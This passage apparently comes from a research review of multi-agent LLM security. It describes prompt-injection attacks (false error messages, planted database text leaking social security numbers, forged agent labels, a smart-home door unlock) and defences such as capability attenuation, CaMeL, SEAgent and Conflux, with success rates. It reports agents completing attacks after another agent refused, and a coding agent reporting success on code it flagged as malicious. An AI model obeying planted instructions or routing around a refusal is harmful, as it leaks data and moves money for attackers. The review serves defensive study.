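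They used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran ten trials of each combination they tested of toolkit, orchestrator, model, input type, and wording of the false error and of the user's request. They counted an attack as successful when the code-running agent would have run the attacker's program. For a malicious web page, they report average success rates of 45 to 64 percent, depending on the toolkit and orchestrator. Three older injection templates succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of attempts in the systems where they tried them. The gap partly reflects the choice of attacks, because the researchers designed the new ones for multi-agent systems and took the older ones from earlier work.

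GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time when the user openly asked for the malicious action, and it never carried the action out. But systems running on GPT-4o carried it out in 58 to 90 percent of attempts when the request came through a web page and a false error. A model's refusal of a harmful request from a user is therefore poor evidence about what a system built on that model will do.

### Calling the agents in a fixed order

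AutoGen lets a designer choose how the system decides which agent acts next, so the study also tested a design-level constraint. Two of the options use an orchestrator that picks freely, and one of these, Magentic-One, also keeps a written record of the task's progress. In the third option, the agents take turns in a fixed order. An attacker can't redirect a choice that nobody makes, so one might expect the fixed order to be safer. These are the attack success rates averaged over the four models:

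| How AutoGen picks the next agent | Malicious web page | Malicious local file |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with a task record (Magentic-One) | 67% | 58% |
| Free choice, without a task record | 70% | 64% |
| Fixed order | 77% | 58% |

The fixed order gave no protection. These averages come from Triedman and colleagues' results for each model. Their summary table swaps the web and file columns, apparently by mistake, and their headline range of 45 to 64 percent uses the swapped figures, but this doesn't change the conclusion about the fixed order. The ten-point difference on web pages is weak evidence that a fixed order makes attacks more likely to succeed, because results varied far more between models. With the fixed order, for example, the web attack succeeded in 60 percent of attempts on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in every attempt on GPT-4o-mini.

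The likely reason is that a fixed order still gives the code-running agent a turn, and each agent can see part of what the others have written, so the code-running agent can still read the false error and act on it. Leaving that agent out of the sequence whenever the user only wanted to read something would be a much stronger constraint, but the study didn't test this.

### Attacks that continued after a refusal

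Some systems completed the attack even though one agent had refused. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code declined to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

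Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and don't say how often they happened, but the cases show why one agent's refusal offers limited protection. The orchestrator is meant to find another way when a step fails, and it may treat a safety refusal like any other failure. A refusal would be more useful if it stopped the whole task, or at least reached the orchestrator as a warning that other agents couldn't override.

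### Tests on later models

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on models from 2026. Two studies of models from late 2024 to mid-2025 found related weaknesses.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malicious software. Seventeen did so in at least one run when a user asked directly, and fifteen when the instruction was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. All 18 did so when another agent passed on the command. The researchers conclude that models follow commands from other agents more readily than commands from people.

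A simpler explanation also fits the results. The agent that received the command had only one job, which was to carry out instructions, and it got the command without the surrounding text that might have looked suspicious. Separating the effect of trust from that of wording would have required a test in which a human user sent that agent the same bare command. The scoring also favored the attacker, because a model counted as vulnerable after one successful attack in up to 18 runs. A model that complied one time in ten would have about an 85 percent chance of counting as vulnerable over 18 independent runs.

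*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an orchestrator directed one agent that queried a personnel database and another that sent email. The software let the database agent read the private table, which held social security numbers, only when the current user had the right to see it. An attacker without that right couldn't get the numbers by asking, however the request was phrased, so the attacker planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator that they needed to be sent to the attacker's address. The access control worked as designed, because this user had the right to see the private table, but the email agent then sent the numbers to the attacker.

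The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it once every 9 to 20 queries, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked it once in 3,000 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Even low rates can matter because the planted text stays in the database. Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days.

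Claude Sonnet 4's resistance depended on its role. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the other agents, the data leaked about once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator no longer detected it as suspicious. With the roles reversed, the attack succeeded at most once every 84 queries, and in most settings it never succeeded. It therefore seems wise to put the most resistant model where outside text enters the system, because even a strong orchestrator can only screen the reports it receives.

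Naik and colleagues also compared the database agent on its own with the same agent working under an orchestrator. For this comparison, they changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table, which doesn't require an email agent.

| Model | Queries per success, database agent alone | Queries per success, with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
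| GPT-4.1 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no successes | 78 to 500 |

A lower number means a more vulnerable system. Adding an orchestrator made the attack more frequent on three of these models and somewhat rarer on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack was rare on o4-mini in both designs. A model's security as a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict its security in a group.

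### A definition based on what the request needs

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation by which actions a user's request requires, regardless of who holds which permission. For a request q, let T_q be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. These actions include tool calls and messages between agents, each with its exact content. An agent commits privilege escalation if it takes an action τ ∉ T_q at any point while the system is working on q.

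This definition covers cases that a list of permissions misses, such as when an agent with permission to pay anyone sends money to a stranger. Because messages count as actions, the mail agent has already escalated if it passes on the planted instruction, even before any money moves.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, which also makes least privilege hard to apply to agents. A task may also have several minimal solutions, for instance when either of two tools would do, and the definition doesn't specify which one counts. The definition works better for judging a run afterwards than as a rule for software to enforce. SEAgent, their proposed defence, instead checks which sources led to a sensitive action.

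One demonstration of the multi-agent version of this problem uses a simulated smart home. The user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier, whose hidden system prompt tells it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking the door, so it sends the request to all the other agents, and the trusted agent that controls the locks unlocks it. The same thing can happen when the search agent has no malicious prompt but reads a planted instruction on a web page.

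The demonstration used AIOS-AutoGen, where every agent receives every message. The attack also worked on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other individually, so it doesn't require broadcasting. Ji and colleagues report no success rates, so their results are evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it is common.

Another of their cases shows the limits of fixing a plan in advance. CaMeL, a defence for single agents, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The homeowner asked it to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the right calls in the right order, but planted text in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the attacker got access instead. This was possible because the plan fixed the sequence of calls but not the ID passed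 to them. A false account number on an invoice would redirect a payment in the same way.

### Labels that influence who gets the work

When an orchestrator chooses between agents with different permissions, it also chooses which permissions can be used. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies what influences that choice. In its benchmark, an orchestrator has four sub-agents, one with a risky goal and three that serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so a sub-agent it has authorised must make every change. It sees a label for each sub-agent, such as the sub-agent's model name or whether that model belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks the labels are false.

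The main results cover eight orchestrator models, mostly from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Reversing the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to be relatives and the other way round, gave the risky sub-agent more influence at each stage:

| Share of tasks in which the risky sub-agent ... | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
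| gave the response that the orchestrator relied on most | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| determined what the system carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Swapping the displayed model names similarly shifted work to the risky sub-agent, raising its share from 64.2 to 79.1 percent. An attacker who can edit a label may therefore gain some access to permissions without changing them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each risk scenario has 63 tasks, which equals the number of combinations of seven label settings, three risky goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. Each combination therefore seems to appear with only one selection of models behind the labels. In the paper's examples, that selection changes together with the label, so some of the difference may come from the models. Another model also judges the runs, although its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human experts on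 a sample of 96.

When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, orchestrators also still acted on the risky response in 72 percent of cases on average. This is the closest available evidence on whether 2026 models still have the weakness that Triedman and colleagues found. It suggests that they do, though it measures misplaced reliance on a sub-agent and not the success of false error messages.

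Mao and colleagues tried hiding the labels and, separately, proving them genuine, with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in three software environments. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, mostly of how well the orchestrator noticed risks and responded to evidence, but the score for final harm got slightly worse in two of the three environments. Proving the labels genuine made final harm worse in all three. A genuine label shows which model runs a sub-agent, but the danger in these tasks came from the goal someone had given the sub-agent.

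## Limits on delegation and on what untrusted data may trigger

If the payments agent were given authority to pay only this week's known suppliers, it could not carry out a planted request to pay a stranger. Limits on delegation like this one restrict who may act and on what. Other constraints restrict which information may trigger an action, whoever takes it. The invoice system needs both because its payments depend on details that arrive by email.

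### Authority that can only shrink

A capability is a token that names an action and gives its holder the right to take it. Agents cannot forge capabilities, because software outside the models issues and checks them. Let C(X) be the set of capabilities that agent X holds for a task. Capability attenuation requires, for every delegation from a parent to a child:

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

Suppose the employee authorizes the orchestrator to read this week's invoices and pay three suppliers, Adler, Brown and Chen. The orchestrator has no payment tool, but it must hold this authority to pass it on. It delegates the payments to the payments agent, which starts a helper for the one transfer that goes abroad.

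- C(orchestrator) = {read invoices, pay Adler, pay Brown, pay Chen}
- C(payments agent) = {pay Adler, pay Brown, pay Chen}
- C(helper) = {pay Chen}

If planted text leads the payments agent to try to start a helper that can pay a stranger, the software blocks the attempt because C(payments agent) does not include that capability. If the planted text reaches only the helper, it can at most make the helper pay Chen the wrong amount, and a maximum written into the capability would cap that amount.

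Agents usually also have standing permissions from their role. The payments agent may be able to pay any of 200 suppliers, whoever asks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the capability sets along the chain, leaving out any that have expired. Under this rule, the payments agent can pay only the three suppliers while it works on this task. The idea is much older than language models, and Tallam traces it to operating systems research and to macaroons, a type of web credential whose restrictions any holder can add to but nobody can remove.

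### Two designs for delegated authority

*DelegateGuard* ties each grant of authority to a purpose. Each grant also specifies the kinds of data its holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and how many further levels of delegation it may start. When an agent delegates, everything in the new grant must lie within the agent's own grant, and the number of remaining levels must fall.

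In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The orchestrator is allowed to send data to the user or to internal systems. It delegates the formatting to another agent, which is allowed only to transform text and send it to the user. A clause planted in the contract tells the formatter to send the confidential terms to an outside address. If the formatter tries, the reference monitor blocks the transfer because the address is not among the formatter's permitted destinations.

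The attacker in this design can plant instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in messages between agents, and any agent that reads them may then attempt any action, but the attacker cannot forge capabilities or bypass the monitor. The researchers built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant the text and three goals: sending data outside, widening a delegate's authority, and acting after the user has cancelled the task. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that any correct implementation of the rules would do the same.

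A more informative test used live conversations between agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it, and every legitimate task still finished. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. A monitor of this kind cannot prevent such leaks because it decides only from the sender, purpose, operation, data labels and destination. If those all match, it must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret alike. In a related test, a detector that inspected the content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

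A fixed list of permitted destinations is much simpler than *DelegateGuard* and would have stopped most of the same leaks. In 26 attacks by an adversary who knew the rules, each design let three leaks through. *DelegateGuard* also refused ten actions that the fixed list allowed. Five were by agents whose task the user had cancelled, and five sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. Both designs depend heavily on the initial grant of permissions. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

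*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls one participant, which may be a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. The attacker can observe which actions succeed and keep control for the whole session, but cannot tamper with the enforcement software or its keys. At each delegation, the software intersects the permitted resources, actions and classes of data, and the delegate inherits every forbidden combination of actions. A typical rule forbids an agent from reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company, even though it has permission for each step.

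Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can affect never increase from one delegation to the next. This guarantee can be loose, because authority may stay the same at every step, and an attacker who controls the orchestrator starts with nearly everything the user granted. The software made the expected decision in all 99 simulated chains of two to eight delegations, but this again mainly shows that the code follows its rules.

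The larger tests use benchmarks for single agents. In AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. The controls reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75 to 100 percent, depending on the type of attack, to zero. The success rate fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that altered records or bookings, and from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks. Most of the attacks that still worked used a type of action that the task itself needed, such as creating a calendar event.

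The controls also blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, another benchmark for injection attacks, but they let through 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks that did direct harm. The agent was authorized to take each of the harmful actions that got through. The results also depend on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. Removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0 to 39.9 percent.

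| | *DelegateGuard* | Muruaga |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Plants text that any agent may read and obey | Fully controls one participant |
| Test of delegation | 45 attacks across five workflows, plus live conversations | 99 simulated chains |
| Main remaining weakness | Secrets sent to permitted public destinations | Harmful actions of a permitted type |
| Effect on ordinary work | No legitimate action blocked in 45 controls | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
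| Time per decision | 1 to 2 microseconds | 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 percent of cases |

The smaller loss in Muruaga's test assumes that a person approves the requests that the software refers to them, and the larger loss assumes that those requests fail. *DelegateGuard* allowed every legitimate action, but its test was easier because the researchers wrote each grant to fit the action. The attackers also differ less than they seem to, because an attacker effectively controls an agent that may attempt anything after reading planted text.

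The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about delegation. Muruaga also tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, and found that it stopped every attack in the domains compared, with similar task completion. Attenuation in multi-agent systems is therefore supported mostly by reasoning and small tests.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Attenuation does not check whether the details in a grant are true. If the account number in a grant to pay Chen came from a false invoice, the money can go to the attacker even when every agent in the chain stays within its limits. One response is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

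CaMeL, which a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2025 for single agents, does this with two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads emails and other outside text and extracts values from them, but has no tools. Other software runs the program and stores the extracted values, which the planning model never sees, as variables. Planted text can change a value but cannot add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo.

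IsolateGPT uses a central model to write the plan and puts each tool in an isolated compartment with its own model. It flags any attempt by a compartment to use a tool outside the plan. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.14 to 0.82 percent. But this protection depends on keeping untrusted text away from the central model. When that model read planted text from a document database, 43 to 55 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm.

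Even a plan made from trusted text can receive an attacker's value as an argument, as the homeowner's case showed. To address this, CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and rules can check these tags before a tool runs. One rule from Nikolaou and colleagues allows a transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. That rule would stop a payment to a false account, but it would also stop every real invoice payment, since the amounts come from emails. A more useful rule would accept the amount from an email but require the account number to come from the company's own supplier list. CaMeL's design protects the choice of actions, but someone must write the right rule to protect the arguments.

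Nikolaou and colleagues' own system checks the whole plan against rules of this sort before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the software reports how, and the planning model can try to repair the plan. Checking in advance saves computation and avoids stopping a task halfway, but it doesn't make it easier to decide which rules to write.

Using CaMeL in every agent does not make the whole system secure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection and running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Planted text in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

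The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its written instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model treats everything from the orchestrator as trusted. That model therefore treated the planted text as an instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

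Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, and an attacker who targeted it would probably succeed more than 0.2 percent of the time. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. The agents ran without rules on tagged values, so the experiments did not test that part of the protection.

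### Following information from agent to agent

SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, lets agents read untrusted text while they plan. It records how information moves through the system and blocks a sensitive action if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern. It has three parts:

- Labels describe the components. A tool's labels show whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. An agent's label is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", which means that nobody has verified it.
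- A graph records who passed information to whom. The software adds an arrow whenever an agent calls a tool, receives a result or sends a message to another agent.
- Policies describe paths through the graph and what to do about them. One policy blocks any path that starts at an external tool with unfiltered output and ends at a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Any number of agents may lie in between.

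In the published example, one agent handles a phone's text messages and another handles its settings. A message contains an instruction to have the settings agent remove the Slack app.

1. The user asks the message agent to read the new text message. The graph now has an arrow from the user to the message agent.
2. The message agent reads the instruction and passes it to the settings agent. The software adds an arrow between the two agents.
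3. The settings agent calls the tool that removes apps. The software adds the tool to the graph and records "Slack" as its argument.
4. Before the tool runs, the software compares the path with its policies, finds a match and blocks the call.

The policy described above covers this case if the tool that fetched the message is labeled "external" and "unfiltered". Checking only the last message would have shown just a request from another agent on the same phone, but the graph still contains the source of the request.

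Ji and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0 percent on AgentDojo and on all nine attack categories in an extended version of InjecAgent, where the unprotected agent's rates ranged from 7 to 80 percent. They found no large benchmark for attacks that pass between agents, so they worked through the smart-home case instead. In that case, the software blocked the request to unlock the door because it started with an unverified agent.

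They measured performance on API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 tasks without attacks. "Correct" is the share of tool calls that matched the reference solution, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless tasks that the defence flagged as attacks.

| Tools needed | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
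| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent did much better here than IsolateGPT and about as well as the unprotected agent. These runs left out SEAgent's memory component, which carries information from one request to the next. With it switched on, average correctness was 68.3 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for the unprotected agent, and on tasks with two tools correctness fell from 74.4 to 50.0 percent. In a separate test with systems of five and nine agents, SEAgent completed slightly to moderately more tasks than the baseline, but the researchers had switched off labelling and policy enforcement, so the false-alarm rate in a multi-agent system is unknown.

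The attack results and the false-alarm results also come from different tasks. In the invoice system, every payment starts with an outside email and ends with a highly sensitive transfer, so SEAgent's general policy would block the real invoices along with the false one. SEAgent allows finer policies that check a tool's arguments, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list, but the protection again depends on that list.

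The labels also have to be correct. For the tests, a model proposed them and people corrected them. Both false alarms on API-Bank arose because Wikipedia was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted, which would remove the alarms but also let text from a page that anyone can edit trigger sensitive actions. Labels can also be too permissive. A tool that reads files on the user's computer would naturally be labelled "local", and the general policy covers only external tools, so a downloaded file with planted text might pass unnoticed.

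SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches. This keeps false alarms low, but an attack nobody foresaw will succeed by default. *DelegateGuard* instead refuses anything the grant does not mention, which blocks legitimate work if someone forgot to include it. SEAgent's policies can also prompt the user, who may choose to always allow a particular path. An attacker could later use this permanent exception by sending planted text along the same path.

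### Requiring permission from everyone who influenced an action

Writing a policy for each dangerous path takes work, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a single rule that uses the permissions an organisation already has. Let I(a) be the set of people and agents whose information influenced action a, and let P(u, a) mean that u has permission to take that action. The software allows the action only if I(a) is known, contains at least one member, and satisfies:

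P(u, a) for every u in I(a)

For example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben have permission to change that record. Each additional source can reduce what the agent may do but can never increase it. The order of steps therefore matters, because an agent that can make a payment on Ava's authority alone may lose that right once it reads a stranger's email.

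Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule privents privilege escalation, which they define as an action influenced by someone who lacks permission for it. The proof assumes that the software checks every action, that the permissions are current and that the action carried out is the one it checked. The most demanding assumption is accurate provenance, meaning that the record includes everyone who influenced the action. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, I(a) omits the attacker. Provenance can also miss an attacker who wrote nothing the agent read. For example, an attacker who controls a message gateway might influence a payment by holding back an email that cancels the invoice.

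In the invoice system, the rule prevents a false invoice from triggering a transfer, because a stranger has no permission to make transfers from the company's account. It also blocks genuine invoices, because suppliers have no such permission either. To let genuine invoices trigger payments, the company would need a trusted step that checks each invoice and takes responsibility for its contents, and deciding when that is safe is most of the original problem.

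A test of 351 simulated delegations shows how much record quality matters. Of the delegations, 208 were safe to complete and 48 were open to attack.

| Whose permissions the software checks | Safe tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

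In this simulation, the rule blocked no safe tasks when the records were perfect and about one in six when they were cautious guesses. In the rest of the evaluation, a program searched small mathematical models of the defence for violations, and the AgentDojo runs covered only actions that read data, so no test with a live model checked whether Conflux stops a harmful transfer or deletion. The running version does not allow delegation, and the proof does not cover agents that delegate to one another. Conflux is best read as a precise specification with a conditional proof, and how much it would hinder a working multi-agent system is still unknown.

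### Restrictions that get lost between agents

Many restrictions never become capabilities or policies. For example, a user may write "don't delete anything outside the login folder" and rely on the orchestrator to pass this on to the agents it calls. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the gradual loss of such rules constraint drift. In one of their examples, a rule against deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" when an agent summarises its context. In another, permission to inspect a production system becomes permission to change it. This can happen without an attacker, because each agent may faithfully follow the version of the rule it received.

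Li and colleagues propose storing important rules as signed records outside the models. Each record contains the rule, a test that software can run, and the rule's scope, expiry date and version. Before a critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside, the software checks the action against the current records and refuses agents that work from an old version. If an agent leaves out a rule when it hands over a task, the software still enforces it, because it doesn't rely on agents to repeat the rules. This works for "do not delete files in this folder", but someone must first turn "be careful with this data" into a test or leave it to human judgement.

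The evidence for the benefit is indirect. Li and colleagues applied a reduced version of their system to 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. Private information had leaked into messages between agents or shared memory in 68.8 percent of the runs. Filtering only the final answer left that figure unchanged, while checking every message and write to memory reduced it to 4.6 percent.

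This is good evidence that checks need to cover the messages between agents. But the test did not include delegation, and it used recorded runs, in which agents cannot react when a check removes something they needed. It also doesn't show how often rules get lost in handoffs. Still, moving a rule out of the conversation seems clearly worthwhile when a violation would be serious and software can detect it.

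### Sub-agents that outlive the agent that started them

An agent can start helpers that keep working after it has stopped. Suppose the employee notices a false invoice and cancels the task. The orchestrator stops, but the helper for foreign transfers is still queued with a valid token for one payment, and it makes that payment when its turn comes.

*DelegateGuard* records the parent of every capability, so cancelling a grant also cancels every capability derived from it. The monitor checks all of a capability's ancestors before each action. A fixed list of permitted destinations cannot enforce a cancellation, because the destination stays on the list after an agent's grant is cancelled.

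Cancellation helps only if someone notices the problem. An expiry time also ends the access of forgotten helpers. Tallam includes one in each capability, but *DelegateGuard*'s test version left it out. A short expiry time may interrupt slow but legitimate work, so the two methods are best used together.

The limit on delegation depth keeps helpers from starting further helpers without end. If the orchestrator may delegate to a depth of two, the payments agent can start a helper, but that helper can't start another. The limit doesn't restrict how many helpers one agent starts. A compromised agent could start a thousand, each with no more authority than its parent. Preventing that requires a cap on the number of helpers or on the resources they share.

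These controls work only on actions that pass through the monitor. A helper that has its own bank password or an open network connection can keep acting after the company cancels its capability. A payment may also go through after the cancellation if the monitor approved it just before the cancellation arrived. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore require the final permission check and the action to happen as one indivisible step. Cancellation cannot reverse a completed transfer.

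Helpers that belong to another company are harder to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation can control a whole system alone only if it governs every agent in it. If the payments agent hands a transfer to a bank's agent, the company can cancel the token, but the bank's agent will stop only if the bank checks the token again before it pays.

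## Dividing roles, communication and memory among agents

The invoice system divides its work among three agents. A single agent with both the inbox and the payment tool could do the same job, and so could a group of agents that all write to one another. Limits on permissions and delegation apply to all of these arrangements, but the arrangement also affects how easily someone can misuse the system.

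### Roles, layouts and memory

A designer first has to decide which agents hold which tools. One agent may hold them all, a planner may write a plan and hand it to a single executor, or a planner may direct several specialists that hold a few tools each. Using specialists applies least privilege to each agent, although the system as a whole still has every tool.

The communication layout, which many papers call the topology, determines which agents may exchange messages. In a star, every message passes through a central agent, as in the invoice system. In a chain, each agent sends its result to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent may message any other, and no agent is in charge.

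Memory can be private, so each agent remembers only its own work, or shared, so every agent can read what the others did and why. Like rules about tools, rules about layout and memory are design-level constraints only if software enforces them.

### Why division might help or hurt

An agent with fewer tools can do less damage if an attacker takes it over. Dividing roles also means that a harmful request has to get past several models, any of which may refuse it. If three agents each independently miss a harmful request 20 percent of the time, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time.

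That calculation holds only if the agents' errors are independent, and in the same system they often aren't. If all three miss the same requests, the figure stays at 20 percent. Communication can make this worse. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent may conform to a wrong peer, or keep an unsupported premise through later rounds of discussion.

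Checkpoints also work only if the agents see enough of a request to judge it. An agent told to type one sentence into a form is unlikely to notice that the form is a phishing email. Three agents that each see a fragment of a request may therefore detect less harm than one agent that sees all of it.

Giving each agent fewer tools does little against a malicious employee, because the employee instructs the orchestrator, which can call every specialist agent and so use all of their tools.

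### A test of 13 designs against malicious users

Running the same attack on a single agent would show which effect is larger, but few researchers do this. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that could also happen in a single agent, and only six of those evaluations tested a single agent for comparison.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, made it for 13 designs. Their attacker is a malicious user who types a harmful request and cannot change the models or the code. The results therefore measure misuse by a user and do not directly measure prompt injection. The harmful requests came from three existing benchmarks for single agents:

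- BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser, such as phishing and fraud.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to write malicious code.
- OS-Harm supplied 44 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

The researchers added 42 to 50 legitimate tasks of each kind. One of the 13 designs was a single agent. Three had an orchestrator directing one executor, and three had an orchestrator directing two, three or four specialists in a star. Two arranged four specialists in a chain or a mesh, and the last four gave agents in a star or mesh access to more memory.

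Each run had one of four outcomes: the system refused while planning, an agent refused after receiving its part of the work, the agents took some harmful actions without finishing, or they completed the harmful task. The system prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

These are the results for GPT-4o, the main model in the study:

| Design | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: legitimate tasks completed | Code: harmful tasks completed | Code: legitimate tasks completed |
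|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| One executor, given a general goal | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| One executor, given a detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56.0% |
| One executor, given one step at a time | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% |
| Three specialists | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |

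In browser tasks, adding an orchestrator with one executor made the system safer, while splitting the tools among specialists made it about three to four times as likely to complete a harmful task. In code generation, every way of dividing the work raised the rate of harmful task completion. The rate fell as the number of specialists grew from two to four, but with four it was still nearly twice the single agent's.

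If we count both completed tasks and runs that stopped after some harmful actions, the browser figures are 24 percent for one agent and 52 to 58 percent for specialists. In code generation, they are 13 percent for one agent and 50, 48 and 43 percent for two, three and four specialists.

Small differences in these results mean little. In browser tasks, for example, the results for three and four specialists differ by four tasks out of 100. Language models judged the outcomes, and after correcting the errors they had found, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the judge on 7 percent of those. They corrected these too, but the unchecked logs probably contain errors at a similar rate. The jump from 10 percent to around 30 is far too large to come from such errors.

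The desktop results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about safety. It completed 4.5 percent of the harmful tasks (two tasks) alone and 9.1 percent (four tasks) with four specialists. But it completed only 2 percent of the legitimate desktop tasks alone and none in any other design, so the low harmful completion rates may reflect a lack of skill as much as caution.

### Why specialists complied

One published example is a request for an email that impersonates a vendor to get confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. As an orchestrator with four specialists, it issued four instructions: fill in the address, fill in the subject, fill in the text and press "send". The specialists carried out all of them.

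Hagag and colleagues attribute such cases to fragmentation. In their star topology, a specialist starts each step with only the orchestrator's instruction in its context. The software enforces this, so the specialist receives the original request only if the orchestrator copies it in.

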